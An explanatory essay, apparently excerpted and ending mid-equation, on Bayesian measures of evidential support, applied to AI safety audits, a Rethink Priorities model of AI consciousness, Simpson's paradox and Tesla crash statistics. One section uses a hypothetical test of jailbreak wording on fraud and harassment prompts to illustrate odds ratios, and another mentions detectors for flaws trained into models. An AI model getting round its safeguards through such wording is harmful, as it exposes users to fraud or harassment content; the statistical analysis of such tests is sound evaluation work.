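Some philosophers have hoped to choose among measures of support by asking how support should vary with the prior. *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties* (Roche, 2014) examines a proposal by Roberto Festa, who held fixed a claim's predictive success, $P(E \mid H)/P(E)$, which equals the probability ratio by Bayes' rule. A measure shows the Matthew effect if, among claims whose probability the evidence raises by the same factor, it assigns more support to those that were initially more probable. The name comes from the line in the Gospel of Matthew that "unto every one that hath shall be given".

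Suppose the probabilities of two claims double, one from 0.1 to 0.2 and the other from 0.4 to 0.8. The increase in probability is 0.1 for the first claim and 0.4 for the second, and the likelihood ratios are 2.25 and 6. Both measures show the Matthew effect, meaning that they assign more support to the claim that was already more probable. The probability ratio is 2 for both claims and is independent of the prior by construction.

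This is consistent with the audit example, where both claims had the same likelihood ratio and the improbable one had the larger proportional gain. Here, both claims have the same probability ratio. A probable claim needs stronger evidence to double in probability than an improbable one does, so its likelihood ratio must be higher.

If evidence rules a claim out, the likelihood ratio is zero whatever the prior was. Roche made this point to correct Festa, who had held that the likelihood ratio also shows the Matthew effect for evidence against a claim, with more probable claims losing more. Festa was right about evidence that lowers a claim's probability without refuting it. The difference between the posterior and the prior depends on the prior even when the claim is refuted, because the claim loses all the probability it had. Suppose one person is 90% sure that every AI system is safe and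 another is 10% sure. If both learn of an unsafe robot, their probabilities fall by 0.9 and 0.1, but the likelihood ratio is zero for both.

Festa also suggested that in some cases the reverse effect is right, and improbable claims deserve more credit for the same predictive success. This has an awkward consequence if the credit is meant to measure how much the evidence supports a claim. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one claim from 0.01 to 0.02 and that of another from 0.5 to 1. Both probabilities doubled, so a measure with the reverse effect must give more support to the first claim, which is still 98% likely to be false, than to the second, which the evidence has proved. The idea still has some appeal, since successful prediction seems more impressive from a bold hypothesis than from a safe one, but none of the three measures defined above has this effect.

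### Evidence without priors

The likelihood ratio is attractive because people who disagree about the prior can agree about the ratio. If an auditor publishes pass rates of 80% and 20%, all readers can use them to update, whether their prior was 0.1 or 0.8.

Likelihoodists, including the statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall, base their whole account of evidence on this advantage. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes their view, statisticians should ask only whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and only where the likelihoods are completely objective. Their central principle, the law of likelihood, is that evidence favours whichever hypothesis makes that evidence more probable. The disclaimer favours X over Y by a ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which can be calculated without a prior.

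This compares two specific claims, whereas the measure $L$ compares a claim with its negation, and "not X" means "Y or Z". The figure of 1.25 for X therefore depends on how probable the disclaimer is if the answer came from Y or Z, which depends on how probable Y is relative to Z. If Y and Z each had a probability of 0.45, the likelihood ratio for X would be 2.

According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, under mild assumptions, the only measures of support for single claims that satisfy the law of likelihood are the probability ratio $R$ and measures that rank claims in the same order. $R$ satisfies the law because it equals $P(E \mid H)/P(E)$, and $P(E)$ is the same for every claim that one piece of evidence bears on, so the claim that best predicts the evidence always has the highest $R$. Someone who adopts the law to avoid priors, and then scores claims one at a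 time, ends up with the measure that has the ceiling. A strict likelihoodist avoids this by refusing to score single claims.

A likelihood ratio of 4 raises a prior probability of 0.01 to about 0.04 and one of 0.8 to about 0.94, and a regulator would presumably act differently in those two cases. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to decide what to do. Royall accepted this, and treated the strength of the evidence as a separate question from what to believe and what to do. The separation is useful in a published report, whose readers have different priors and different decisions to make, but anyone who has to decide will eventually need a prior.

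### Likelihood ratios for composite claims

Most claims in safety evaluation are composite. If a claim $H$ can be true in several mutually exclusive ways $H_1, \dots, H_n$, the probability of the evidence given $H$ is an average over them:

$$P(E \mid H) = \sum_i \frac{P(H_i)}{P(H)}\, P(E \mid H_i).$$

The weights are priors. Each is the share of $H$'s prior probability that belongs to one way of being true.

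The unknown system from the preceding section shows how much the weights matter. A safe language model would give a polite, well-written refusal with probability 0.9, a safe system of another kind with probability 0.1, and an unsafe system with probability 0.5. The effect of the weights appears when we swap the priors of the two safe kinds and change nothing else.

| | Original mix | Swapped mix |
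|---|---|---|
| Prior of "safe language model" | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Prior of "safe system of another kind" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Prior of "safe" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the refusal if safe | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Likelihood ratio for "safe" | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| Posterior of "safe" | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The prior of "safe" is 0.60 in both columns, and each kind of system behaves as before, but the refusal is evidence against safety with one mix and evidence for it with the other. If $s$ is the share of language models among safe systems, the likelihood ratio is $0.2 + 1.6s$, which rises from 0.2 to 1.8 and equals 1 when $s$ is one half. Two laboratories could therefore agree on how each kind of system responds, and that 60% of systems are safe, but still publish ratios on opposite sides of 1 because their values of $s$ differ.

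The swap also lowers the likelihood ratio for the narrower claim, "safe language model", from 3 to 2.45. It falls because the claim's negation covers both unsafe systems and safe systems of other kinds, and the swap changes their proportions. The likelihood ratio between "safe language model" and "safe system of another kind" is 0.9/0.1, or 9, in both columns.

Statisticians call a likelihood ratio averaged in this way a Bayes factor. They can avoid the weights by judging each composite claim by the version that best predicts the evidence. For "safe" that version is "safe language model", and the ratio becomes 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, whatever the mix. This removes the priors, but it also counts the refusal as evidence for "safe", even though the refusal made safety less probable in the original mix. The ratio shows only whether some kind of safe system predicts the refusal better than unsafe systems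 do.

The likelihoodist is partly right, because a likelihood ratio can be calculated without priors when both claims are specific enough to give the evidence a definite probability. But it depends on priors when a claim covers several possibilities that give the evidence different probabilities, as "safe", "aligned" and "conscious" all do. An investigator can still publish the separate likelihoods (here 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5) and let readers choose how to weight the possibilities.

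### The same test in different patients

Weights that come from a measured population may not look like priors. A medical test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) are averages over the patients in some study. If the test detects severe disease more easily than mild disease, its sensitivity will be higher in a hospital than in a family practice. Medical textbooks nevertheless often present both figures as fixed properties of the test, as if only the prior changed from one clinic to another. The physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to the problem in 1978, and researchers now call such differences spectrum effects, after the range of patients a study includes.

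Mark Lachs and colleagues measured such an effect in 1992 with a dipstick test for urinary infection. They grouped patients by how likely the doctor thought an infection was before seeing the test result.

| | Infection thought likely | Infection thought unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 56% |
| Specificity | 42% | 78% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative result | 0.19 | 0.56 |

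A plausible explanation is that patients with marked symptoms tend to have infections that are easy to detect, and that those of them without an infection often have something else that makes the test positive. Whatever the cause, a doctor cannot safely combine one group's ratio with the other group's prior. Suppose a patient with few symptoms has a 20% chance of infection and tests negative. The ratio of 0.19 would lower that chance to about 5%, but the ratio measured in similar patients, 0.56, would lower it only to about 12%.

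Safety tests have the same problem. Researchers who build a detector for hidden flaws need flawed models to test it on, and may have to create them by training the flaw in. If flaws that arise by accident are subtler, the detector will be less sensitive to them, and the published likelihood ratio will be too high. The detector may also raise many false alarms on complicated sound models if the only sound models in the test were very simple and well-behaved.

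A likelihood ratio can be the same in every subgroup but different in the total. Suppose a detector flags 80% of flawed and 20% of sound chatbots, and 40% of flawed and 10% of sound robots. The ratio is 4 for both. Now take 100 chatbots, 10 of them flawed, and 100 robots, 50 of them flawed. The detector flags 28 of the 60 flawed systems and 23 of the 140 sound ones, which gives a ratio of 2.8. The ratio falls because most of the flawed systems are robots and most of the sound ones are chatbots, and the detector flags robots half as often as chatbots, whether flawed or sound. An investigator should use 4 if they know which kind of system was flagged and 2.8 if they don't.

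### The reference class problem

An investigator may know that a system is a language model, made by a certain company, adapted for medical use and connected to the internet. Each of these facts puts the system in a different class, with its own rate of flaws and its own likelihoods. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn raised this problem with the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, whose chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether we count him among Englishmen or among people with tuberculosis.

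Philosophers have usually treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that versions of it also arise for theories of probability as degree of belief, as logical support and as physical tendency. He argued that the theories that escape the problem do so only by leaving it unclear why probability should guide anyone's beliefs or actions.

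Hájek split the problem into two questions. The first is what the probability of an event really is, and Hájek's answer is that an event only has probabilities conditional on other facts. Smith, for example, has one chance of survival given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and these do not conflict. The second is which of these conditional probabilities a person should rely on, and Hájek conceded that this problem remains.

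Likelihood ratios can also depend on the choice of reference class, since "the probability of an alarm if the system is flawed" refers to a class of flawed systems. A common rule is to use the narrowest class for which there are good data. The rule is sensible, but its two requirements conflict, because narrower classes resemble the system more closely but contain fewer examples, and the narrowest contains only the system itself. Investigators therefore have to judge which features affect both the flaw and the alarm. Statistics about the class cannot replace that judgement, but they can show how much depends on it. If the likelihood ratio is about 3 in every reasonable class, the choice of class hardly matters.

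### Odds ratios that shrink in the total

In the detector example, the total differed from the subgroups because the kind of system was related to both the flaw and the alarm. Statisticians call a third factor that distorts a comparison this way a confounder. One widely used measure can differ between the subgroups and the total even without confounding.

A jailbreak is wording that a user adds to a prompt to get around a system's safeguards. Suppose a tester gives an assistant 100 fraud prompts and 100 harassment prompts, each once unchanged and once with a jailbreak. The odds ratio is the odds of an unsafe answer with the jailbreak divided by the odds without it.

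| Prompts | Unsafe without jailbreak | Unsafe with jailbreak | Difference | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Harassment | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 2.3 | 5.4 |

The odds go from 1/9 to 1 for fraud and from 1 to 9 for harassment, so both odds ratios are 9. In the total, the odds go from 3/7 to 7/3, so the odds ratio is 49/9, or about 5.4. The arithmetic is correct, and exactly the same prompts appear with and without the jailbreak, so confounding can't explain the lower ratio in the total.

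A 40-point rise in probability multiplies the odds least when it is centred on 50%, because odds change by a smaller factor near one half than near 0 or 1. The subgroups rise from 10% to 50% and from 50% to 90%. Their average also rises by 40 points, but from 30% to 70%, which is centred on 50%, so its odds grow by a smaller factor than either subgroup's.

Statisticians call the odds ratio non-collapsible, meaning that its value for the total need not be an average of its values for the subgroups. The difference in rates and the ratio of rates are both collapsible. Here the difference is 40 points in both subgroups and in the total. The total ratio of 2.3 is an average of the subgroup ratios, 5.0 and 1.8, weighted by each subgroup's share of the unsafe answers without a jailbreak (one sixth and five sixths). The total ratio depends on the mix of subgroups, but in a comparison like this one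 it always lies between the subgroup ratios.

The odds ratio is 9 for a prompt whose type is known and 5.4 for a prompt drawn at random from the whole set, and neither is the single true value. The 9 also combines different fraud prompts. If some of those are much more likely than others to get an unsafe answer, the odds ratio for a typical single prompt is probably higher than 9. Two research teams can therefore publish different odds ratios for the same jailbreak just because one of them split the prompts more finely. When unsafe answers are rare in every subgroup, the problem almost disappears, because the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of rates.

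### Choosing a measure

Philosophers have defended several measures as the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists arguments for the difference, the likelihood ratio and the share of doubt removed, and reports some consensus that there are compelling objections to the probability ratio. It also quotes Hájek and James Joyce, who suggest that the measures may capture "distinct, complementary notions of evidential support". This view is the most useful for evaluators, because they use the same result to answer several different questions.

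Anyone deciding whether to release a system needs to know the posterior probability that it is below the standard and the cost of being wrong. The benefit of new evidence then depends on how much it changes that probability. If releasing a system below the standard would cost $10 million, a pass in the audit lowers the expected loss from releasing a robot by about $2.1 million and from releasing a chatbot by about $1.4 million. The likelihood ratio does not show this difference because it is the same for both systems, and the share of doubt removed is larger for the chatbot.

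The difference also suits questions about classes and their parts, because the changes in probability for mutually exclusive claims add up to the change for the claim that one of them is true, as they did for the unknown system. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that only the difference and measures that rank claims the same way have a closely related property: if A and B are mutually exclusive, the evidence supports "A or B" more than A alone exactly when it makes B more probable.

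The likelihood ratio is better for comparing how informative a test is in groups with different base rates, or for combining several tests. Suppose a robot passes a second audit with the same pass rates as the first, and the two results are independent once we know whether the robot meets the standard. The probability that it meets the standard rises from 0.10 to 0.31 after the first pass and to 0.64 after the second. The difference is 0.21 for the first pass and 0.33 for the second, and the probability ratio is 3.1 and then 2.1, although the two audits were equally good. The likelihood ratio is 4 both times, and 16 for the two passes together. Only the likelihood ratio, and measures equivalent to it, give independent evidence the same strength regardless of what came before. If the audits tend to miss the same faults, they are not independent, and multiplying their ratios exaggerates the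 evidence.

Most people understand a probability ratio such as "three times as probable", and for rare events it is close to the likelihood ratio. But it needs to be reported with the prior, because "three times as probable" could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 30% to 90%. The likelihood ratio is about 3 in the first case and 21 in the second.

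## Likelihood ratios in a report on AI consciousness

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, Rethink Priorities, January 2026) estimates how probable it is that humans, chickens and two kinds of AI system are conscious, meaning they have subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. It gives the strength of the evidence as one likelihood ratio for each kind of system, and concludes that the evidence is against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively.

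### From indicators to a probability

Researchers disagree about what makes a system conscious, so the model uses 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, in which consciousness depends on a central store that makes information available to the whole system. Others are informal. Under the "Person-like" stance, the evidence for consciousness is that the system feels like a person to deal with.

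Each stance has its own probability calculation, which starts from 206 indicators, fairly specific properties such as being made of carbon compounds or doing well on a set of visual puzzles called ARC. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as biological similarity and intelligence, which are in turn evidence for consciousness. The stance determines which features matter and how much.

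Shiller and colleagues chose a strength for each link in this chain from nine-point scales and converted it into likelihood ratios. If a feature gives "strong support" and is "strongly demanding", meaning that unconscious systems rarely have it, its presence has a ratio of about 6.7 and its absence about 0.3. For a weak link, the ratios are about 1.2 and 0.88. The strengths for each stance come from a literature review and talks with specialists. They could not have been measured, because nobody can check which systems are conscious.

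The choice of scale makes a large difference. When Shiller and colleagues merged the scale's nine points into five for 11 of the stances, the results kept their direction, but many became weaker. On global workspace theory, the probability that humans are conscious fell from about 0.80 to about 0.4. Given the model's prior of 1/6, the likelihood ratio fell from 20 to about 3.

The data came from surveys in which experts estimated the probability that a system has each indicator. Sixteen experts, six of whom answered every question, responded for the 2024 language models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Two experts responded for chickens. Shiller and colleagues themselves supplied the answers for humans and for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used fixed scripts to imitate a psychotherapist. They then used the probabilities to randomly draw a yes or no for each indicator, ran the model on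 hundreds of such sets and recorded the posterior from each run.

### The published ratios

All four systems start from a prior of 1/6. The table gives the overall results, which weight the stances by how plausible 13 consciousness experts found them. It also gives the lowest and highest results for single stances. The last column is calculated from the stance posteriors.

| System | Overall posterior | Published ratio | Posteriors by stance | Ratios by stance |
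|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28.33 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 7.5 to 120 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 4.6 | 0.20 to 0.82 | 1.3 to 23 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.10 to 6.6 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.03 at most | 0.15 at most |

Shiller and colleagues worked backwards from the posteriors to the ratios by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. For humans this gives

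$$\frac{0.85/0.15}{(1/6)/(5/6)} = \frac{5.67}{0.2} = 28.3.$$

The second decimal place in 28.33 isn't meaningful, since any posterior that rounds to 0.85 would give a ratio between about 27 and 29.5. Two of the other ratios don't quite match the posteriors beside them. The ratio of 4.6 for chickens corresponds to a posterior of 0.48. For ELIZA, the ratio of 0.05 corresponds to a posterior of 0.01, but the reported posterior of 0.006 gives a ratio of 0.03, so the evidence against consciousness is about 33 to 1 rather than 20 to 1.

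The overall ratio of 0.43 for language models combines thirteen stances, and the evidence supports consciousness on four of them (Cognitive Complexity, Person-like, Simple Valence and one version of recurrent processing theory) and counts against it on the other nine. The posterior is highest on Cognitive Complexity and lowest on Biological Analogy and Field Mechanisms, which links consciousness to electromagnetic fields. The evidence against consciousness in ELIZA is strong on every stance, so the four stances that favour it in language models do not favour it in every program that can hold a conversation.

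### Do the ratios depend on the prior?

A likelihood ratio that describes only the evidence should be the same whatever the prior. But Shiller and colleagues report that with a prior of 0.5, the posterior for humans is 0.95. The odds rise from even to 19 to 1, so the ratio is 19, not 28.33, which would have given a posterior of 0.97. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because a posterior that rounds to 0.95 implies a ratio of at most about 21.

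Averaging over stances can produce a gap like this. Suppose two stances get equal weight, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100 under the first and 1 under the second, because under the second the indicators have no bearing on consciousness.

| Prior | Posterior, first stance | Posterior, second stance | Average | Ratio implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.010 | 0.256 | 34 |
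| 1/6 | 0.952 | 0.167 | 0.560 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.745 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.949 | 2.1 |

The evidence and both stances are the same in every row, but the implied ratio falls from 34 to 2.1. To see why, write $w_i$ for the weight of stance $i$, $L_i$ for its likelihood ratio and $p_i$ for its posterior. Bayes' rule holds within each stance, so $p_i = (1-p_i)\,L_i$ times the prior odds. Averaging both sides over the stances, and then dividing by the average of $1-p_i$ and by the prior odds, gives

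$$L_{\text{implied}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (1-p_i) L_i}{\sum_i w_i (1-p_i)}.$$

The implied ratio is an average of the stances' ratios, each weighted by the probability, under that stance, that the system is not conscious. At a prior of 1/6, that probability is 0.048 under the first stance and 0.833 under the second, so the first stance's ratio of 100 gets only about 5% of the weight. A higher prior shifts even more weight to the second stance.

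Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging is not Bayesian. It keeps the weights of the stances fixed, whatever the evidence. A fully Bayesian calculation would also shift weight towards the stances that had made the evidence more probable. In that calculation, if the prior for consciousness were the same on every stance, the overall ratio would not depend on that prior. It would still depend on the initial weights, as the ratio for any composite claim does.

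However, averaging may not explain the difference between 28 and 19, because the published overall figures appear to be medians. For language models, the median posterior is 0.57 for one stance, above 1/6 for three others, and at least 0.02 for each of the remaining nine. The average of these medians would be about 0.10 or more, whether the stances are weighted equally or by the experts' weights. The published figure is 0.08, so it is probably the median of all the runs from all the stances.

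Using the median should not cause the problem, because raising the prior raises every run's posterior without changing the order of the runs. The same run stays in the middle, so the implied ratio stays the same. Random variation between simulations may explain the difference for humans. When a posterior is close to 1, a small error in it changes the implied ratio considerably, since posteriors of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 imply ratios of 19, 24 and 32.

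The median has a disadvantage too, because it is barely affected by how far the four favourable stances are above the rest. If the overall posterior for language models were the average using the experts' weights, the ratio would be at least 0.57 instead of 0.43, and the evidence would look weaker even though the runs were the same.

### Whether the direction is safe

Shiller and colleagues don't endorse the posteriors, and they warn readers against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They have more confidence in the direction of the evidence and the ranking of the systems, which they checked by running the model with average priors of 0.1, 1/6, 0.5 and 0.9. Each prior is a distribution over possible values, and they used two that average 0.5, called Uniform and Moderate. Moderate is more tightly clustered around 0.5.

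The direction and ranking held throughout, with one exception. On the "pure" version of recurrent processing theory, which associates consciousness with information looping back through a system, the evidence supported consciousness in language models under the Uniform prior but counted against it under the Moderate one. Shiller and colleagues suspect that uncertainty within this stance had more effect because evidence shifts the Uniform prior more easily.

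That explanation does not fit the model's equations. If the model assesses one system at a time, as it did here, and $m$ is the mean of the prior distribution, the posterior is

$$P(C \mid E) = \frac{m\,P(E \mid C)}{m\,P(E \mid C) + (1-m)\,P(E \mid \text{not-}C)}.$$

The formula does not include the spread of the distribution, so Uniform and Moderate should give the same answer. If the evidence on this stance is close to neutral when the prior is 0.5, random variation between simulations would be enough to reverse its direction.

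Averaging posteriors across stances can reverse the apparent direction of the evidence, even without random variation. Suppose that two equally weighted stances have likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. With a prior of 0.1, the average posterior is 0.17, so the evidence seems to support consciousness. With a prior of 0.9, the average is 0.83, so the same evidence seems to count against it. This reversal can happen only when stances disagree about direction, as they do for language models. The stability that Shiller and colleagues found is therefore limited to these four systems and five priors, and they would have to check it again for any new system if they used an average.

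### Objections to the priors and the weights

*Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)* (Shiller, Clatterbuck, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers questioned the inputs. When one reader asked how to choose a prior, Derek Shiller replied that the team had settled on 1/6 early on. Shiller added that the team would probably have reconsidered if that prior had given very implausible results for humans, chickens and ELIZA across the board.

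The team also uses the plausibility of the results for those three systems as one of its main checks on the model's accuracy. A better check is hard to think of, since we can't observe consciousness in others. But this one is weak if the team would have changed the prior after implausible results, and weaker still because the team supplied the answers for humans and ELIZA.

The same reader objected to averaging over theories whose weights are guesses. Suppose we ask seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance, and 60%, 20% and 20% choose those answers, in that order. The average power is about 45, which is absurd, and the right conclusion is that the children don't know. Shiller answered that the team did not give extra weight to its own members' preferred stances because it wanted a result that people with different views could accept.

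This is a reasonable aim for a public summary, but the 13 experts who rated the stances disagreed widely. On a scale from 0 to 10, three of them gave Biological Analogy a 9 and two gave it a 0, so its average of 5.5 describes neither group. A reader who agrees with either group will learn more from the results for individual stances than from the overall figure.

Another reader thought that current theories of consciousness are too poor to move anyone far from their prior, and that the project felt somewhat like "cargo cult science". The team suggested that the model could include this view as another stance, "Theoretical Scepticism", on which every feature gives very weak support. That stance would behave much like the one with a ratio of 1 in the example above. If it had half the weight in an average, the posterior for humans would fall from 0.85 to 0.51, and the implied ratio from 28 to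 about 5.

### "AI systems" as a class

Shiller and colleagues give likelihood ratios for two kinds of AI system but none for AI systems as a whole, and the overall ratio can't be calculated from those two alone. In a collection of only 2024 language models and copies of ELIZA, the average probability of consciousness could be from 0.006 to 0.08, depending on the mix. With equal numbers of each, it would be 0.043, which implies a ratio of 0.22. The ratio would be 0.39 if nine in ten were language models and 0.07 if one in ten were.

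Each of these two kinds ends up below 1/6, so any mix of them does too, but a class that includes other AI systems might not. Shiller and colleagues chose the 2024 language models because they were widely used and well understood, and did not consider them the best candidates for consciousness. They suggest that AI systems that control robot bodies or run on biological material may do better on the stances where language models do worst. The 2024 group also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as most leading models now do.

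The results therefore support the statement "the evidence is against consciousness in 2024 language models", but not the same statement about AI systems in general. They give even less support to the claim that no AI system is conscious. The claim that the evidence against language models is much weaker than the evidence against "simpler AI systems" should also be treated with caution, because ELIZA is the only simpler system in the study.

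The same question about classes arises for the prior. Mathematically, 1/6 can stand for the share of conscious systems in a reference class, and Shiller and colleagues ask whether that class should be all complex machines, all computers or all chatbots developed after 2022. They avoid the choice by treating the 2024 language models as a single system, which also removes any differences among those models before the calculation begins.

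### The updated model and a second framework

An article in *The Economist* on 20 August 2026 about the search for consciousness in language models draws on the Digital Consciousness Model. According to a note by Shiller and colleagues, the article uses the same model and indicators, but with updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version. Any difference from the January figures could therefore come from the data, the calibration or both, and would not show that AI systems have become more or less likely to be conscious.

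In September 2026 a group that included Google DeepMind researchers and Arvo Muñoz Morán, who also worked on the January model, proposed a different structure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories by the level of description they treat as critical for consciousness. The five levels are a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its self-maintenance as an organism, and its interaction with an environment. The framework has 37 indicators. Evidence at one level can change the probabilities at the others, whereas the January model runs each stance separately.

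A strict version of the framework assumes that a system that meets the condition for consciousness at a deeper level also meets it at every shallower one. Consciousness must then be at least as probable at the shallower levels, because a claim is at least as probable as any claim that entails it. Chandaria and colleagues reject this assumption because patients with complete locked-in syndrome are awake and conscious but cannot move, so they lack the behaviour that the first level requires. In the general version, meeting the condition at one level only makes it more likely that the system meets it at the next.

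The overall probability is again an average of posteriors, this time weighted by how confident someone is that each level is the critical one. The formula assumes that evidence about a system does not bear on which level is critical, so the weights stay fixed. A ratio calculated from the average would depend on the prior, as in the example with two stances.

In Chandaria and colleagues' calculations, the weights make no difference for a healthy adult human, who has all 37 indicators and gets a probability of 1.000 at every level. For current language models, the result ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the weights and on how someone reads the indicators. The inputs are invented for illustration, and Chandaria and colleagues warn that this is not an empirical range for the probability of consciousness. The January figure of 0.08 lies inside this range, but most other figures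 would too, so the two results do not corroborate each other.

The September framework is also more explicit about which population a likelihood ratio describes. Chandaria and colleagues note that a ratio calibrated on humans may not hold for a very different kind of system, much as the ratios for the urine dipstick differed between groups of patients. If an indicator cannot be measured in a system, its ratio should be 1. If it can be measured but has a rival explanation, it is weaker evidence than it would be in a human. Humanlike conversation is an example, because a language model learns to imitate human writing. The interactive tool published with the framework still uses a single set of ratios indexed to humans, and Chandaria and colleagues advise users to adjust them for the population they are assessing.

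## Totals that reverse the subgroup results, and the record of automated driving

When two AI systems face different mixes of prompts, the one with the better total can be worse on every kind of prompt. Suppose assistant A answers 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, and assistant B answers 100 easy prompts and 900 hard ones.

| Prompts | Unsafe answers from A | Unsafe answers from B |
|---|---|---|
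| Easy | 18 of 900 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
| Hard | 20 of 100 (20%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| Total | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 136 of 1,000 (13.6%) |

B is safer than A on both easy and hard prompts, but its total rate of unsafe answers is more than three times A's. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens because most of A's prompts were easy and most of B's were hard. B's total is 9.8 percentage points higher than A's. Its harder mix of prompts adds 12.8 points, calculated with the two assistants' average rates at each difficulty, and its safer answers subtract 3.0, calculated with their average mix.

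A total always lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates, so the reversal also required B to do worse on hard prompts than A did on easy ones. If B's rate on hard prompts had been 1.5%, its total could not have exceeded A's under any mix of easy and hard prompts.

### Standardised rates

A standardised rate is a total recomputed with the same stated mix of prompts for every system. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, A's rate is 11% and B's is 8%. With A's mix the rates are 3.8% and 2.4%, and with B's mix they are 18.2% and 13.6%. The mix changes the size of the gap, but B does better with any mix because it does better in both subgroups. When each system does better in at least one subgroup, as Terra and Sol did in OpenAI's table, the order can also depend on the mix.

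The reversal is consistent with the earlier proof that a class claim cannot become less probable while every exclusive part of it becomes more probable. That proof adds up probabilities that already reflect how common each part is, and the matching figures here are shares of all answers. Unsafe answers to easy prompts make up 1.8% of A's answers and 0.1% of B's, and unsafe answers to hard prompts make up 2.0% of A's and 13.5% of B's. These shares add up to the totals, and B's total is higher because its share for hard prompts is higher. The rates in the table are conditional, since each divides by the size of its own subgroup, so they can all be lower for B while its total is higher.

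### Which figure to trust

Simpson's paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote a paper on it in 1951, but Karl Pearson described it in 1899 and George Udny Yule rediscovered it four years later, according to Scientific American's *How a statistical paradox can make research findings fall apart*. In the best-known case, from the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants to graduate study, yet women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments. Peter Bickel and colleagues found that women tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

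The total is sometimes the fair comparison, even when it reverses the subgroup results. The numbers in the table for A and B could also come from a test in which 2,000 users are randomly assigned, half to each assistant, and testers record whether each conversation contains an unsafe answer. The rows are now short and long conversations instead of easy and hard prompts. B tends to give longer replies, so 900 of its conversations run long, compared with 100 of A's, and long conversations are more likely to contain an unsafe answer. The totals, 3.8% for A and 13.6% for B, are now the fair comparison because B's tendency to make conversations longer is part of its effect on users, and splitting the results by length would hide the harm this causes.

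We cannot tell these two situations apart by any calculation on the table. Simpson made the same point in 1951 by attaching two stories to one set of numbers, one about playing cards and one about a medical treatment. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal reasoning, later gave the rule that we should adjust for common causes, which influence both which system is used and the outcome, but not for consequences of the system. In the first test, difficulty is a common cause, or confounder, because it affected both which assistant got a prompt and whether the answer was unsafe. In the second, length is a consequence of the assistant. What a model says during a test is also a consequence of the model, so splitting results by what it says can mislead in the same way.

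Scientific American gives the example of a drug that does better than a placebo overall but worse among men and among women. It finds no universal answer about which result to trust and recommends more research. Pearl's rule is more definite. Taking a drug does not change a patient's sex, so if sex affected both who took the drug and who recovered, the separate results for men and women are the better guide, unless some other common cause is missing from the data.

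Berkeley is harder because an applicant's sex may influence the choice of department, through schooling or expectations, which would make the department partly a consequence of sex. Someone investigating the admissions committees needs the results by department, which show whether each department favoured men among its own applicants. A university asking why it has so few women also needs the total, which shows how women fared in the whole process, including whatever steered them towards crowded subjects.

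### Tesla's headline figure

Crash records of automated cars raise all these problems, and they contain far more data than most safety tests. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches and must be ready to take over. Electrek reports that Tesla's safety page gives one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference.

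Much of it comes from the choice of comparison group. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, two senators objected that Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle is towed (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The national category is broader and includes many milder crashes. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, also points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old, and most cars of that age lack modern safety features. Koopman calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery".

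Comparing FSD with other Teslas avoids both problems, but not the objection that assisted miles are mostly freeway miles, where crashes are rarer. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, tested that objection on Autopilot, Tesla's older system. From mid-2018 to early 2021, Tesla's quarterly reports implied that cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla did not say which kinds of road those miles were driven on, so Goodall took the road mix from a study of 28 cars, in which roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph accounted for 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles. The relative risk came from a study of 3,500 drivers, which found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

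The first quarter of 2021 shows how the adjustment works. Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If $x$ is its freeway rate, then

$$0.93x + 0.07 \times 2.01x = 23.9,$$

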